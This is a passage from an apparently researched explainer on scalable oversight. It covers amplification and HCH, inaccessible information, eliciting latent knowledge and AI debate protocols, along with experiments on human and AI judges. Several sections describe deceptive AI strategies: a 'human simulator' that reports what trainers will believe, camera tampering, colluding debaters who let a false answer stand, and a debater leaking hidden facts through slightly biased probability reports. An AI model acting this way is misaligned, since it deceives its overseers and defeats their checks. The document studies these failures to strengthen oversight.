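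AlphaZero improves in a similar loop, but the results of finished games correct its mistakes. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines the replies, including the value judgements they make in doing so, such as how much disruption to accept for a cheaper railway.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle, with a short program in place of the person. In one, a table σ lists where a shuffle moves each of 64 items, and the question is where an item ends up after k identical shuffles, for k up to 63. The program halves the problem using

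σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

so a question about 40 shuffles becomes two questions about 20. It never sees the whole table, but it can look up where a single shuffle moves one item. M learned nearly as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. The loop called the program only 7,000 times for this puzzle, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

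So the loop can work without known answers, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles don't show whether people can split real questions into subquestions. They expect that people can, partly because the split needn't be efficient. M can learn from it if the answers to the subquestions help even a little. The puzzles also test only underived knowledge, since every answer follows from the table.

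### A tree of people

If the training worked perfectly, M would answer as the person would with help from M, which would answer as the person would with help from M, and so on. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, a recursive abbreviation for *Humans consulting HCH*. It amounts to a tree of people in which the one at the top consults b others, each of whom consults b more. A tree with d levels below the top contains

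1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

people. If each person consults ten others, five levels give 111,111 people. At an hour each, they do about 56 years of full-time work. With ten levels, there are 11 billion people and they do over five million years of work. HCH itself has no bottom level, and a comment on Christiano's post points out that reaching it would take infinitely many training steps, so a real system can only approximate it.

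Let W be everything the people in the tree know or can look up, and let A be the answer at the top. If A depends on some unknown fact X only through W, the data processing inequality gives

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;W).

If everyone in the tree is a copy of the same person with the same documents, W is no larger for 11 billion people than for one, because the tree adds a huge amount of computation but no evidence. W grows only if some of the people find out something the others don't know, for example by reading different documents or running experiments.

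The tree is well suited to factoring 55,409,243, which takes about 900 divisions. The person at the top can give 30 primes to each of 30 people, who each pass one prime to each of 30 others. Someone at the bottom will find that 6,997 divides the number exactly. More generally, Christiano says in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that any search is easy to split up if people can recognise a good answer. But if the person at the top hasn't heard who won an election, the 11 billion copies haven't heard either.

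The trained model may also be unable to give answers that the tree could derive. HCH could factor a six-hundred-digit number by trial division because nothing limits its size, but M has to produce the answer with its own limited computation. Mistakes can also build up. If each answer needs three correct replies from the level below, an answer five levels up depends on 243 answers at the bottom. If 1% of bottom answers are wrong, all 243 are right only 9% of the time. The programs in Christiano and colleagues' experiments reduced this problem by not answering when the replies were inconsistent.

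### Facts that no subquestion reaches

In the interview with Filan, Christiano gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as an example of something nobody can learn by breaking down a question. Someone has to go and look or, he adds, perhaps run "some crazy simulation of Earth from the dawn of time". Training on large amounts of text puts many such facts into a model's weights.

In the 2018 experiments, M started with random weights and had no such facts. A developer today would more likely start with a language model already trained on much of the internet. If the person asks this model for the tower's height, it will probably give the right number, and W then includes what is in M's weights. The inequality no longer prevents the person from learning the height, but the person can't check it without another source. If M's answer is wrong and nobody notices, training M to imitate Amp(M) will reinforce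 the mistake.

In principle, a large enough team could read all of M's training data and draw its own conclusions. Christiano points out that this doesn't fit amplification, which requires M to be able to do every subtask itself. For example, a model may know the height of the Eiffel Tower without knowing how to learn it from an encyclopedia.

### What Alice is thinking

In 2020, Christiano described what he called inaccessible information, which *Introduction to inaccessible information* defines roughly as anything a model knows that an outsider can't reliably learn. Such information is harder to check than the height of a tower, which a second source can confirm.

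Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she says. To predict her well, the model may develop a detailed representation of her thoughts, but it hasn't learned to describe them. The trainers can't simply reward correct descriptions, because they don't know what she is thinking. Similarly, they can check a prediction of what a bank statement will show more easily than a claim about how much money someone really has.

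The trainers could instead reward descriptions that sound plausible and fit together. A model that truthfully reports what it has worked out about Alice might do well, but so would one that works out which answer the trainers will believe. Christiano thinks the second strategy may be simpler to learn. The model can already predict people, whereas an honest report needs extra machinery to translate its representation of Alice into words.

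Trainers can even rate an honest report below a false one. In an example from *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a man named Bob refuses ice cream every third day. If he refuses it on a cold day, the trainers may find "because it is cold" more convincing than the true explanation.

Christiano concluded that amplification and debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, would probably not be enough on their own, because there would eventually be knowledge that they never produce. He still considered amplification the best concrete strategy, and knew of no other approach that made progress on this problem in theory.

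He worried that people who can direct AI systems only by what they can check would lose out to AI systems that use everything they know. He compared such people to a company run entirely on easily measured results, which would use up whatever it didn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and its ability to maintain its own code.

### Planets without Newton

Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines a world where people have invented machine learning but don't know Newton's mechanics. They record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a model that predicts them accurately. Flint supposes that the model has in some sense discovered the laws of gravity, because they are the most compact way to make the predictions. But nobody can read the laws off its weights. If the trainers also ask for a short explanation in words, they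 can reward only explanations that seem plausible to them, because they don't know the laws themselves.

One commenter doubts that the model would have discovered Newton's laws at all, because people could predict the movements of the heavens long before Newton. The objection to this example is fair, since ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions reasonably well with combinations of circles, and Saturn covers only a small part of its 29-year orbit in a few hundred days. So the laws might be absent from the model rather than inaccessible. Another commenter suggests having the model predict how far away the planets are, which would take more than a description of their paths across the sky.

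Flint blames the way developers build such models. They set up a test and search for any model that scores well, instead of designing one whose workings they understand. Flint notes that people design aeroplanes and microwaves, and that a chopstick factory would be odd if it made random shapes and scored each one.

Christiano replies that the success of design in other fields is a good reason for hope, but that in AI design is "being badly outperformed by search". He is more optimistic about design in the future, when AI systems may do it. For now, he prefers to prepare for the case where developers keep using search. He would switch to design if making search safe looked hopeless enough.

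A third commenter raises the case of a carefully designed system that reads a book. The system then contains ideas that nobody put there by hand and that its designers may not understand. Flint agrees that a designed system would probably still search for explanations of what it observes, and argues only that people should design the basic architecture. The commenter, who works on an architecture of this kind, replies that inaccessible information is still a very hard problem with such a design. So design might make a model easier to inspect, but it wouldn't by itself give an overseer what the model has learned.

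### Letting the overseer learn from the data

A few weeks after describing inaccessible information, Christiano proposed a way for the overseer to learn from the model's training data. He called it learning the prior, also known as imitative generalization. The method searches for written notes that summarise the data, and people judge both the notes and what follows from them.

Barnes explains it with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. All the huskies in the labelled photographs are standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and the other is that a picture shows a husky if its lower half has a lot of white. An ordinary image classifier may learn the second rule, which most people would find absurd, and then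 fail on the photographs of huskies on grass.

The method uses this human judgement to choose the notes z that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(y|x,z).

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data. P(y|x,z) is the probability the person would give to label y for photograph x if the notes were true, and the sum covers all the labelled photographs. Models learn to imitate both judgements, so people don't have to make millions of them. Suppose someone gives the rule about fluffy dogs a prior probability of 10% and the rule about white pixels 0.1%. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the first scores higher by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. People then use the notes to label some new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labelling.

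The notes give people information from the labelled photographs without their having looked through them all. In the tree, the notes would add to W, which more thinking can't do. For a language model, the notes might be a reference manual, chosen because people who trust it become good at predicting the next word on web pages. It could contain the height of the Eiffel Tower.

Christiano was excited about the idea at first, but by the time of his interview with Filan he thought a text-only manual would not be enough in general. For example, a network with a billion weights might simulate how atoms move. Finding a text that contains a billion numbers is much harder than adjusting a billion weights, and someone who had the text could say where the atoms are but not where the people are. Much of the information about shapes in an image classifier also takes far more space to express in words.

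Barnes considers replacing some of the text with a neural network whose parts have written labels. For example, neuron 327 might be labelled as a detector of dogs' ears. The labels could be wrong, since calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the labelled photographs just as well. A person might catch this mistake by noticing that the supposed husky detector doesn't respond to ears, fur or tails. It is unclear whether people could understand a large network well enough to catch such mistakes.

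Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". The later *notes on learning the prior* likewise don't present it as a complete plan for making AI safe, and they identify the central issue as how to represent the background knowledge.

### Getting the model to report what it knows

Another approach tries to make the model report its own knowledge honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show if an AI system carries out a plan. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may in some sense know about the tampering, because it needs that information to predict the pictures, and the problem is to train it to tell people.

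A model's trainers can reward correct answers to questions that they can answer themselves. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), this could produce either a direct translator, which puts what the model has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would infer from the camera images. The two give the same answer whenever the person's inference is right, but differ when someone has tampered with the cameras.

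ARC offered prizes for ways to favour the direct translator. One suggestion was to reward answers that vary with the model's internal state, since a human simulator might ignore most of that state. In a counterexample from ARC's *ELK prize results*, the simulator can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that would fit the pictures. Its answers then vary as required but don't report what the model knows.

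In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero after training and the people evaluating the answers don't notice. An honest agent that has noticed would report its best guess from the other measurements, while an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept would report no wind. Feedback can't separate the two agents if they gave the same answers throughout training.

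The theorem rules out certainty that training produces honest agents, but training may still often produce them. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues assume that all agents make the best possible use of what they know, and explicitly set aside cases where an AI knows more only because it has more computation. Amplification can help most in those cases.

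Another of their examples shows how the two problems can occur in the same task. A drone sends a person its camera picture and laser scanner readings, but the person can't interpret the scanner's cloud of points. Part of the task is geometry, which a team of people could split up and work through. Recognising a particular object from its shape may depend on what the AI learned from thousands of earlier flights, which the team can't derive from the readings.

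*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes work by Burns and colleagues that found patterns in a model's internal activity related to whether statements are true, without labelled answers. But according to *MechELK* (2026), this method can't distinguish knowledge a model fails to express from knowledge it lacks.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, with evaluators ranging from poor to good, and then asking it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal one. The hope is that the model will use what it knows to go beyond any evaluator it was trained with. But Friedl and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee here too if training is based only on the model's behaviour. Eliciting latent knowledge remains an open problem.

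### Preferences are evidence too

An AI system that helps choose a transport plan also needs to know what people want, and it can't work that out from timetables and budgets. In amplification, the person who splits the questions brings in their own preferences through their choices. Other residents' preferences are included only if someone asks the residents or already knows what they want.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a lower bound on how much communication agreement can take. Suppose there are n agents, some of them people and some AI systems, and m objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree if, with high probability, the scores that any two of them expect differ by at most ε on every objective. In the worst case, any method of reaching agreement requires them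 to exchange at least

c × m × n² × log₂(1/ε)

bits, where c is some positive constant. Twice as many objectives double the bound, and twice as many agents quadruple it. Tightening the tolerance from 1/16 to 1/256 also doubles it, because the logarithm rises from 4 to 8.

Nayebi's assumptions are mostly generous. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, their messages arrive intact, and everyone knows which states each agent can tell apart. The number of possible states is finite, and the agents may start with different beliefs about how likely each one is. Since the bound holds even with unlimited computing power, extra thinking can't remove it. Having less computing power can make matters worse. Nayebi's method for agents with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible states.

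The theorem shows only that some objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, and others may need much less. For one person, one AI system, one objective and a tolerance of 1/1,000, the bound is about 40 bits times the unknown constant, which may be a trivial amount. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore depends on the number of separate objectives being enormous. He advises agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

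An AI system could also reach agreement by changing people's minds instead of learning what they want, and this would count as success under the bound.

A language model has read a great deal about human preferences, so it may not need to ask people much about common questions. But there may be no written record of how much noise the residents of one street would accept in return for a faster train, and then the only way to find out is to ask them or see how they react.

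## Debate: how two arguing models inform a weaker judge

Debate gives a second model a reason to look for mistakes that could go unnoticed in amplification, where nobody gains by finding errors in M's answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person judges which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model gains by exposing the other's errors. Copies of a model that only exchange answers in a multi-agent discussion have no such incentive. The person's verdicts serve as rewards during training, and afterwards a single model can answer without a debate.

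### A lie about a sum

Suppose the judge has a list of 1,024 numbers but no time to add them up. A debater, Alice, claims the total is 50,007, when it is really 50,000. The judge asks her for the sum of each half of the list. She answers 24,900 and 25,107, and the judge confirms that these add up to 50,007. At least one of the two sums must be wrong, because correct sums would add up to 50,000.

Her opponent, Bob, has added up the list and disputes her sum for the second half. Alice must now say how much of the 25,107 comes from each of two groups of 256 numbers, and again at least one of her sums is false. After ten rounds, only one number is left. Alice has had to claim that it is, for instance, 62, but the judge looks at the list and finds 55.

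Alice can split the error between the two halves, but at least one of the sums she gives for them must still be false. If she had given the true total, all her later sums could have been true, and Bob would have had nothing to expose. Her best strategy is therefore to be honest from the start.

The judge did ten additions and read one number instead of doing 1,023 additions. The judge had the list throughout, so the debaters supplied computation but no new evidence about the numbers. Bob's ten choices between halves amount to ten bits, exactly enough to pick out one number from 1,024, but Bob computed them from the same list.

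This works only if Bob tries to win. If the two models collude, Bob can dispute correct sums and let the false total stand. A judge who chose halves at random would expose a lie about a single number only once in 1,024 debates on average.

### What a judge can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers. The debaters need 200 rounds to settle how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰, after which the judge checks whether one number is prime. The fastest direct method the paper cites would take around 10³⁰ steps.

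The general result is about judges that run in polynomial time. Working alone, such a judge can decide the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement x, the judge can decide the problems in NP, because x can be a solution that is easy to check. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when there is some x for which the judge agrees with her whatever y Bob chooses. Each further round adds another "some" or "whatever" to this condition. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. It includes P and NP and is probably much larger.

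The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies its test without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy for debates between real models. They hope debate will work in practice because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim they say needs testing. Human judges may reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results for weaker AI judges.

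A judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge has to inspect. In its method, called cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob names one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. For a circuit with about a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate. The judge reads those 20 bits plus one each for the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of 23. For every problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits needs to grow only logarithmically with the question's length. But these debaters are all-powerful too, so Bob can always find the faulty step.

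### Errors that neither debater can find

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. So he knows that Alice is lying about at least one range, but to pick a range that contains a factor in every round, he would have to factor the number. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will win.

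In this case, Bob could convince the judge by explaining the test, if the rules allowed it. Other errors have no such short proof. A physicist may be sure that a long derivation contains an error but be unable to find it. The judge can't believe everyone who alleges a hidden error, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound derivation. This problem, called obfuscated arguments, also arose in experiments with human debaters that didn't involve cryptography.

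One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then check every step and point to a mistake, and the judge only has to look at that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that under such rules the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. For example, a person checking a contract drafted by a model might read only a few disputed sentences. Alice's trick with the ranges no longer works, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

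They also explain why two debaters are necessary. Other theorems let a weak judge check a single powerful prover's claims, but they rely on a precise mathematical description of the test. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, so a judge can only learn about it by asking people questions. The main theorems about single provers fail under that restriction.

The number of samples a judge needs can be very large even if it doesn't grow. When people's judgements vary at random, the judge has to estimate how often they would accept the disputed step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the protocol for this case, which uses 192 × d² × log 100 samples, where d is 150 times a measure of how strongly the final answer depends on small errors in the judgements. If that measure is 1, settling one disputed judgement takes about 20 million samples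 or more. The figure was chosen to make a proof work, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer samples.

The bigger drawback is that this protocol requires writing out the whole argument. Debate appealed to researchers partly because two models could explore a small part of an enormous argument without writing out the rest.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation* introduces prover–estimator debate, which keeps the debates short but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for further debate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off that probability turns out to be.

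Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error among ten subclaims again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

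The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. If her conclusion needs all ten subclaims, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and say that one of them is probably false. Each estimate is so close to correct that she gains little by correcting it. The method therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. True claims that have only unstable arguments lose, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept in order to keep false claims from winning.

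They prove that Bob can match a dishonest Alice on average, using computation "comparable" to hers. This comparison leaves out a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem false. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

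*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol, in which Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes or choose one of its subclaims at random. Suppose a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of picking one of these at random, without knowing which papers are bad. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn her argument, and Bob would have just a 2% chance of picking it. He therefore objects that her argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

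If each subclaim rests on further subclaims, the chances of catching a false claim at each level multiply. With d levels and a sensitivity of ρ at each, a false claim has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing. For three levels of 99 subclaims and a sensitivity of 4, this is 1/64. If Alice is honest and knows the answers, she never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied. When her claim is false, about 300 debates give a 99% chance of at least one loss, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements. The guarantee holds for each individual question rather than on average, and following the rules is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

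This protocol doesn't help with the sum of 1,024 numbers. Both halves have to be right, so the sensitivity is 2 in each of ten rounds, and the resulting 1/2¹⁰ is no better than the one in 1,024 a judge gets by choosing at random. The original debate about the sum does better only because Bob can add the numbers and find the error. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on a factor of about ρᵈ if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it and can't rely on a debater to know where the error is. The new protocol is therefore well suited to evidence from many partly redundant sources, but not to a long proof in which every step is necessary.

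### Learning what convinces the judge

All these theorems are about what good debaters could do, but training has to produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't yet know the judge's standards. They receive a series of questions, propose an answer to each and argue about it. They then hear the verdict on the argument, but never the correct answer.

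Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments based on what they will learn from the judge's verdict. This doesn't make cooperation a substitute for debate in oversight, because the cooperating debaters already share the goal of finding the right answer, and an overseer can't assume that.

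Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. In some cases, debaters make only d mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer key with k errors, it makes little more than k mistakes in the long run. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore train a model that is wrong much more often.

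Lechner and colleagues also question whether computation will be AI systems' main advantage over people. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. The AI proofs of 2026 suggest that computation matters a lot too. But if much of a model's advantage comes from learned facts, its judge will often lack evidence as well as time.

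### Facts the judge cannot check

Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin. Let X be the result, J everything the judge already holds, and T the transcript of the debate. The judge can learn at most I(X;T|J) bits about the result from the transcript. In the debate about the sum, this limit was zero. Here it could be one bit, because the debaters have seen the coin and the judge hasn't. But if Alice must argue for heads and Bob for tails, and both argue equally well whatever the coin shows, the transcript doesn't depend on the result and the limit is again zero.

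Letting the debaters choose their answers doesn't solve the problem. They may both say "heads", but if the judge can't tell who is right, wanting to win gives them no reason to be truthful. Debate therefore has much the same difficulty with inaccessible information as amplification.

Debate works better when a disputed fact has consequences that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation* describes a hypothetical debate about a large change to a program that narrows to which version of a software library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. The judge learns from the debate which fact to check, but gets the external information by looking it up.

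### When the debaters know different things

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for how much two models can gain from each other's knowledge. He represents what makes an answer good as an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions. Each model's knowledge covers some of the directions in this space, and its best score is the length of the part of the arrow that lies in those directions. Let K be the better model's score alone, and let η be the length of the further part that only the other model covers. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the combined score is √(K² + η²). The advantage of debate is

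Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

With K = 0.8, an η of 0.1 gives an advantage of about 0.006, while an η of 0.6 gives 0.2. Similarly, if someone walks 8 kilometres east and then 1 kilometre north, the northward kilometre adds only about 60 metres to their distance from the start. When η is small, the advantage is roughly η²/(2K), so halving the other model's private knowledge cuts the advantage to a quarter.

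This steep fall comes from the geometry and needn't hold for other ways of scoring. For example, if one model can answer 80 of 100 quiz questions and another knows ten of the remaining 20, pooling their answers adds ten points. The formula also assumes that standards for good answers are linear and that judges score perfectly, and Young acknowledges that neither is true in practice.

A more basic difficulty is that the formula assumes debate pools everything the two models know. Young's own analysis of incentives shows how this can fail. Suppose an answer scores 1 if both models contribute their private knowledge and 0.8 if both argue their own sides instead. Each model receives this score, plus a bonus if it argues its own side. If the bonus is above 0.2, the model that moves first prefers to argue its own side, the other does the same, and the answer scores 0.8. In the game that Irving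 and colleagues propose, the debaters care only about winning and gain nothing from the quality of a joint answer, so the incentive to pool knowledge could be weaker still.

The formula gives Δ = 0 for two identical models, since neither knows anything that the other doesn't. Young calls this the degenerate case and argues that the complexity theorems matter in practice only when the debaters' knowledge differs. But Δ compares debate with the best single model, trained by a judge who can already score its answers perfectly, so it doesn't measure what a weaker judge learns. Two copies of the same model can debate the sum of 1,024 numbers, and a judge who couldn't have added them up learns whether the total is right. Identical debaters may therefore still be useful for oversight.

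### Choosing which facts to show

When debaters can show the judge real evidence, they choose which evidence it sees, so an honest debater can pick informative evidence. Irving and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When one debater chose pixels to support the true digit and another chose pixels to support a false one named in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the dishonest debater could switch to a different false digit during the debate.

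Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse a general version of this game, called feature debate, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* Both debaters know everything about the world, and on each turn a debater reveals one true fact, or feature. The judge updates correctly on each fact but considers at most N facts from each side. If the answer depends on at most N facts, the judge reaches the correct answer, because one honest debater can reveal them all. If it depends on N + 1, the verdict can be completely wrong.

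For example, suppose the question is whether all 20 doors of a building are locked. They are, but the judge initially thinks each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Each debater gets 15 turns. The honest debater shows the judge 15 locked doors, while the dishonest one presents irrelevant facts. The judge then puts the chance that the last five doors are all locked at 1/2⁵, or about 3%, and sides with the dishonest debater. If the question is instead whether the number of locked doors is odd, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen all 20 doors.

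A dishonest debater can also use up the other side's turns. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice objects to a holiday in Bali because a passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Such an objection takes one turn to raise and at least one to answer. If a debater raises enough of them, the judge will run out of patience before they are all answered.

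Debates work better when each fact is independent evidence for or against a claim. The strength of the evidence then adds up, and each side does best to show its strongest facts. The judge can still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, three facts each multiply the odds in favour of a claim by 4, and ten facts each halve them. All thirteen facts together give odds of 64 to 1,024, or about a 6% chance that the claim is true. But if each side may show only three facts, the judge arrives at odds of 64 to 8 and thinks the claim is about 89% likely.

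This judge ignores that the debaters selected the evidence. A more careful judge knows that there are 13 relevant facts and that each side shows its strongest ones first, so it can work out that the seven unseen facts might each halve the odds and so reverse the verdict. Kovařík and Carey also suggest comparing debates with different speaking orders. If the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

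A debater's choice of facts matters even when the judge reaches the right verdict. A debater who correctly argues that a city should build a tramway can cite its running costs, or equally relevant facts that also turn the judge against the mayor. Holland and colleagues measure this by the number of bits of information a debate reveals to the judge about some hidden matter that the question isn't about.

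In doubly-efficient debate with noisy human judgements, Alice has to report the probability of each step's result, and she could use these reports to reveal a hidden fact. If the measure of sensitivity is again 1, the rules tolerate errors of up to 1/600. When the true probability is 50%, Alice could therefore report 50.1% if the hidden fact is true and 49.9% if it is false. The protocol then draws the step's result at random with the reported probability. Someone who knew the code would learn almost nothing from one result, but after seeing a million of them could guess the hidden fact correctly about 98% of the time. The amount Alice reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while she keeps winning.

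Holland and colleagues propose a check for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't eliminate it. Their measure counts both bits that mislead the judge and bits that teach the judge something useful, so a high value isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation. But a judge who is being misled in this way can't rely on Bob to object. Bob's reward depends only on the verdict, so he has no reason to supply facts that would correct the judge's view of the mayor.

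## Experiments on AI help for judges

How well debate works depends a good deal on what the judge lacks. In some experiments, the judge could easily answer the question by reading a text that only the debaters can see. In others, there is no hidden text, and the judge doesn't know the subject or can't work out the answer. Nearly all the early successes came from experiments with a hidden text.

### Judges who cannot see the text

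These experiments used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read it chose between them. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. The 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that the judge represents a non-expert, and a person who has read the story represents an expert. Researchers can measure how close debate brings the non-expert's accuracy to the expert's.

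Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. In one experiment, about half of New York University's debate team served as debaters, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters. Their judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

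A genuine quotation in the transcript can give the judge evidence from the story that the judge didn't have. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, also tried questions with no hidden text, including the hard science questions in GPQA. On those questions, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

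Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, object that hiding a text from the judge creates an artificial barrier and is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability. The objection is fair for a short story, which the judge could read. But someone responsible for a million lines of code is in much the same position as a judge without the story, because they can't read all the code but can look up any line that a debater quotes.

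### Judges who do not know the subject

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues asked human judges about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

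Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Even after debate, the judges may have done little better than guessing. The study had 507 people in five experiments, or about a hundred in each, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

Combining several people's separate verdicts on a debate helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when the more confident verdicts counted for more. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. Confident verdicts were also more accurate, with judges right 61% of the time overall but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

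Nobody can work out the history of supersonic flight by reasoning alone, and these debaters had no certified quotations to show. The judges' new information therefore came from knowledge stored in the debaters' weights, and the judges had to decide which of two accounts to believe. A consultant can pass on the same knowledge, but if its account is false, the judge has no rival account to compare it with.

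The same debates did much less for AI judges:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. But the contrast with people is partly due to different starting points, because a judge that is already right 93% of the time has little room to improve through debate, while the people began below 50%.

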